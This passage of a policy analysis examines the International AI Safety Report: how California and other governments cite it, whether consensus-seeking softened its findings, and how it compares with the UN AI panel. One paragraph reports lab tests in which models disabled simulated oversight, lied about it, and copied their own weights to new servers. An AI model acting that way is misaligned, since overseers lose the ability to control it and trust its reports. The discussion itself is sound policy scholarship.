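A count of citations would make the report look more influential than it was. Officials may cite a report to support something they have already decided to do, as the New York sponsors did, or they may be repeating one another. In California, the governor's policy paper and two committee analyses mention the report, and the law uses some of its wording. But in much of this, committee staff and legislators were repeating what the governor's group had borrowed from the report.

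The California Report and the International AI Safety Report, from which it borrowed, had several people in common. The California Report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, both wrote for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio reviewed the California draft of March 2025, as did Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley, who is on the author list of the Second Key Update.

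If the same researchers write both the scientific review and the policy paper that cites it, the citation is weak evidence that the review persuaded anyone new. The committee staff's decision to put the evidence dilemma on their first page is better evidence, because they chose it to persuade legislators. The overlap of researchers is not improper, since the California group named its reviewers and few people know the subject well enough to do such work.

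Counting citations can also miss influence, because an official may change a draft after reading the report without citing it. And a count from California, New York, Australia and the UK does not establish how officials use the report in Brussels, Ottawa, New Delhi, Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore or Beijing.

A defender of the report could reply that supplying a shared vocabulary and an answer to objections counts as a use. Committee staff need definitions that company lobbyists cannot easily dismiss as partisan, and an international scientific review is harder to dismiss than a campaign group's briefing. The evidence dilemma also let supporters of SB 53 admit that the evidence was incomplete and still argue for a law. California's staff used the report much as governments at the Bletchley Park summit had intended, although California had no seat there.

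The reply is convincing about the debate but less so about the law, because SB 53 sets its scope by computing power and revenue, so the definition of AGI that the committee staff borrowed has no legal effect. The law does leave room for a stronger use of the report. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the law's main definitions so that they reflect "scientific literature" and widely accepted standards. If the department cites the report for a change and the legislature adopts it, readers will be able to compare the old and new definitions.

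## Whether the search for agreement weakened the report

Critics who say the search for agreement weakened the report may mean that the need to agree softened the findings, that the ban on recommendations left governments with nothing to act on, or that the report covered the wrong subjects. These complaints need separate answers, because a bluntly worded report could still cover the wrong subjects.

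### Softened findings and the comparison with the IPCC

No named critic seems to have accused the report in print of softening its findings. The closest published criticism is of another body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published on 8 July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained of a "smoothed broad consensus" in the panel's first publication. They argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it makes those disagreements visible. Ireland's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel did dissent, but because he found the interim report too negative.

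Much of the suspicion that seeking agreement weakened the report comes from climate science. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the IPCC as the inspiration for his report. IPCC scientists write the long assessments, but representatives of 195 governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write that governments are more likely to build a finding into policy if they have approved it, but that the process typically takes five to seven years and political interests can dilute the science. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues thought the danger was greatest where experts must assign likelihoods to uncertain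 future events, and the AI report covers many such questions.

Bengio modelled the report's international panel on the IPCC's but did not adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments, and as Chair he has the final say. Under that procedure, the American officials who declined to back the 2026 report could have held up its summary until the wording changed. Instead, the report was published without their backing. If anything softened the text, it was more likely the writers' own caution or their response to reviewers than a government veto.

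The report's contributors have always acknowledged that they disagree. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from Wellington, Knott asked how a group that disagreed had decided what to include. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote only that contributors "differ on some points".

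### How two editions describe losing control of AI

The 2025 report called the probability of losing control of AI "particularly contested" compared with that of other risks. It said that some experts considered loss of control in the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe. These views appeared in both the executive summary and the chapter on loss of control.

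The 2026 chapter describes only two groups of experts, those who find loss-of-control scenarios implausible and those who find them likely enough to merit attention given their severity. It no longer treats the belief that loss of control will probably happen as a separate position, and it no longer gives a time frame. The executive summary leaves out the disagreement and says that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk but are improving in relevant areas.

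This could be softening, because the 2026 summary does not mention that some experts had considered loss of control likely. But the summary also leaves out that others considered it implausible, and the chapter itself contains more worrying evidence than its predecessor. It describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. The chapter still reports that some experts take the risk of human extinction seriously, and it now also gives the sceptics' reasons, which are that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

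The later edition describes what experts believe less precisely, but its account of what models have done is no milder. Neither edition explains the change, which could just as easily have been made to shorten the text as to please everyone.

Vagueness is probably the more serious drawback of writing for so many contributors. Nearly everyone could accept the 2025 finding that progress might be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", because hardly any outcome would contradict it. The 2026 report gives an equally wide range, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration by 2030, but Bengio's team tried to make it more useful by adding four scenarios from the OECD and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

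### Bommasani's objection

Rishi Bommasani, who helped write both full editions and the California Report, makes an argument that undercuts the charge that seeking agreement weakened the report. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) separates three jobs: researchers generate evidence by running studies, other people synthesise it so that policymakers can find and understand what matters, and experts form a consensus by working out what they agree on. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy and thinks it should remain a synthesis, but he finds "a complete void" in consensus formation.

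If he is right, the criticism that the report diluted a consensus is mistaken, because the field had no consensus to dilute. The report described the range of views its writers found.

Bommasani also takes the IPCC as his model, but he is interested in how its scientists deal with one another. They meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. When they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms for different likelihoods, and they can describe rival interpretations or attach dissenting comments. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to try something similar, because researchers respect it and he considers the summits too political. The AI report has no equivalent on loss of control, since neither edition's account of the dispute gives a probability or the number of experts who hold each view.

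Bommasani is defending a project he worked on, and the distinction between synthesis and consensus is less clear in practice than in his paper. Under the UK's 2024 rules, the Chair and secretariat are to try to bring Panel members to agreement. In their foreword to the 2025 report, the British and French ministers promised to continue an effort "to drive global scientific consensus". Writers can also weaken a synthesis by choosing wording that every reviewer will tolerate.

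Still, his diagnosis fits the loss-of-control passages better than the charge that the report was diluted. It also suggests a different remedy, which is to ask experts what they expect, have them debate the question and publish the result. Giving governments and reviewers less influence would not reveal how many experts expect a loss of control.

### Nothing to act on

Published criticism that such work gives governments nothing to act on is also easier to find about the UN panel than about the report. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wrote that such work "only produces the appearance of 'doing something'" while leaving the distribution of power and wealth unchanged. It wanted the panel to name the ownership and business model of the big technology companies as its central finding. Josephine Teo, a minister who wanted to use the research, made a much milder version of the criticism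 when she asked in New Delhi for "operable guardrails".

Pouget and colleagues give the usual argument against making recommendations, which is that an assessment should address the decisions policymakers face but will lose scientific credibility and get caught up in global politics if it tells them what to decide. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, his co-chair on the UN panel, declined to make recommendations because doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

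The governments that commissioned the International AI Safety Report also had incompatible policies. The EU imposed mandatory requirements while the United States preferred voluntary frameworks, so almost any firm recommendation would have put off one of them.

The ban helped to bring China, the United States and the EU into the same project in 2023. It did not keep the United States in, and the support it won was fairly shallow, since governments were endorsing a process that required little of them. The drawback is easy to see in the 2026 chapter on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers must decide whether there should be rules on the access and permissions that AI systems receive in different environments. They note that keeping AI out of critical environments may sacrifice benefits and that letting it in may increase risk, but they go no further. This gives a minister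 a clearer account of the decision but little help in making it.

Some governments have drawn practical conclusions anyway. Australia's industry department, on its page about the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that the report makes no recommendations, but sees a "further need" for developers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management because future progress is uncertain. Participants in a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and shape how risks are tracked in China. The summary doesn't identify the speakers or the law, so this claim needs checking. If true, it is one of the more substantial uses any national government has made of the report.

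The climate comparison suggests that adding recommendations to the report might not have changed much. Bommasani links the IPCC's assessments closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Climate negotiators were already meeting to write treaties and needed an agreed account of the science. The AI report's recommendations would have gone to the same summits as its findings, where hosts choose a new theme each time and no government has to respond.

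### The Carnegie assessment

The complaint about scope does have named authors. On 27 August 2024, after a workshop with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues published the fullest early assessment of the project. They called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and then set out its limits:

- It covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, leaving out systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms that already had large effects on society.
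- It covered only risks, although many countries cared at least as much about benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK had set the procedures by itself.
- The writers relied on published sources and had no way to use classified or company data or to hear from the public.
- The mandate lasted only a year.

Two of the paper's authors had worked on the report themselves. Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, is listed in the 2025 report's secretariat, and Kwan Yee Ng, another co-author, helped write both full editions.

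They predicted that a narrow focus on risk would frustrate countries, such as France and China, that worried more about missing out on AI. Less than six months later, France put adoption and investment at the centre of its summit. The complaint about the mandate is now out of date because the project continued, but the one about participation still holds, since the number of countries nominating Panel members has not risen above 30.

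But Pouget and colleagues did not want Bengio's report to cover everything, because more topics would slow the work and give governments more to disagree about. They proposed two assessments. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrow one every year on the risks of advanced AI, with wider participation and a permanent host, perhaps the OECD or the International Science Council.

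### Why the 2026 report covers less

The 2026 report moved in this direction. It dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the global research divide and market concentration. It kept the section on the labour market, added one on human autonomy, and otherwise concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The International AI Safety Report gave three reasons for narrowing its scope. First, careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is thinnest, because the evidence dilemma is most acute there. Second, the Bletchley Declaration had singled out risks at the frontier, while recognising broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. Third, a narrower report would complement other assessments, particularly the UN panel's. Bengio wrote that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but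 did not say who had asked for what.

This choice of topics is hard to explain as a search for easy agreement. A group that wanted that would have kept bias, which the 2025 report listed among the well-established harms, and dropped loss of control.

The narrower scope also removed material that governments could readily have used. Regulators can most easily justify rules against harms that are already well documented, and several of the subjects Bengio's team dropped were of that kind. Governments had to wait five months for a substitute, until the UN panel published comparable work in July.

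### The UN scientific panel

The UN panel resembles the report in its rules but has a much wider subject:

| | 2026 International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members under two co-chairs |
| Role of governments | Nominees comment on drafts | Member states appoint the members, who serve in a personal capacity |
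| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses |
| Recommendations | None | None |
| Planned output | Full editions and shorter updates | Annual reports and thematic briefs |

The UN panel also shares members with the report. Besides Bengio, it includes Hoda Heidari, who helped write the 2025 report; Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel; and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two of the report's senior advisers. Two Americans and two Chinese experts also sit on the UN panel.

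The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents findings in seven areas, including agriculture, jobs, human rights and child safety. It covers benefits, such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and harms that get little space in Bengio's narrower report. In one example, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers. The panel estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

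On the most dangerous risks, the panel relied partly on Bengio's other project, citing the 2026 report for the evidence dilemma. It also warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The discussion of risk has not been diluted so far, although Pouget and colleagues had feared that a purely scientist-led UN process would dilute it. Tucker and colleagues instead complained that the panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence and the harms of existing systems too little.

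They also wanted the panel to explain how it settles disagreements and to publish its members' financial interests. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, by contrast, praised experts from different countries for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" so quickly. The panel's disclaimer records broad agreement and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point, but it doesn't identify who disagreed about what. The 2025 International AI Safety Report was more open about disagreement, presenting three views on loss of control.

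### Governments' response, and whether one could replace the other

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. The panel had a more prominent place there than Bengio's report had at the Paris summit. The response was polite but divided. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. Some participants thought the panel had helped extend the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety, and others found the dialogue abstract.

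Governments also have less control over the panel than some of them wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that developing countries asked for a channel through which governments could guide the panel's work, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The panel has the UN's name and worldwide membership, but governments have not negotiated its findings as they do at the IPCC, so they can ignore a conclusion they dislike as easily as they can ignore one in Bengio's report.

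For now, the panel and the report complement each other. The panel covers bias, privacy and the environment, and it plans briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. It gives loss of control only a few paragraphs, while the 2026 report has a full section on the capabilities involved, the laboratory evidence and possible safeguards. If the report ended, the panel would have to do much of that technical work itself.

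The UN panel's assessment could still replace the report in practice. Ministers with time for only one assessment may prefer the UN's, particularly if their countries never had a seat on Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel. The report also still lacks a long-term home, and the UN panel is an obvious candidate to provide one. But the UN panel's position is not secure either. It has a three-year remit, and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.
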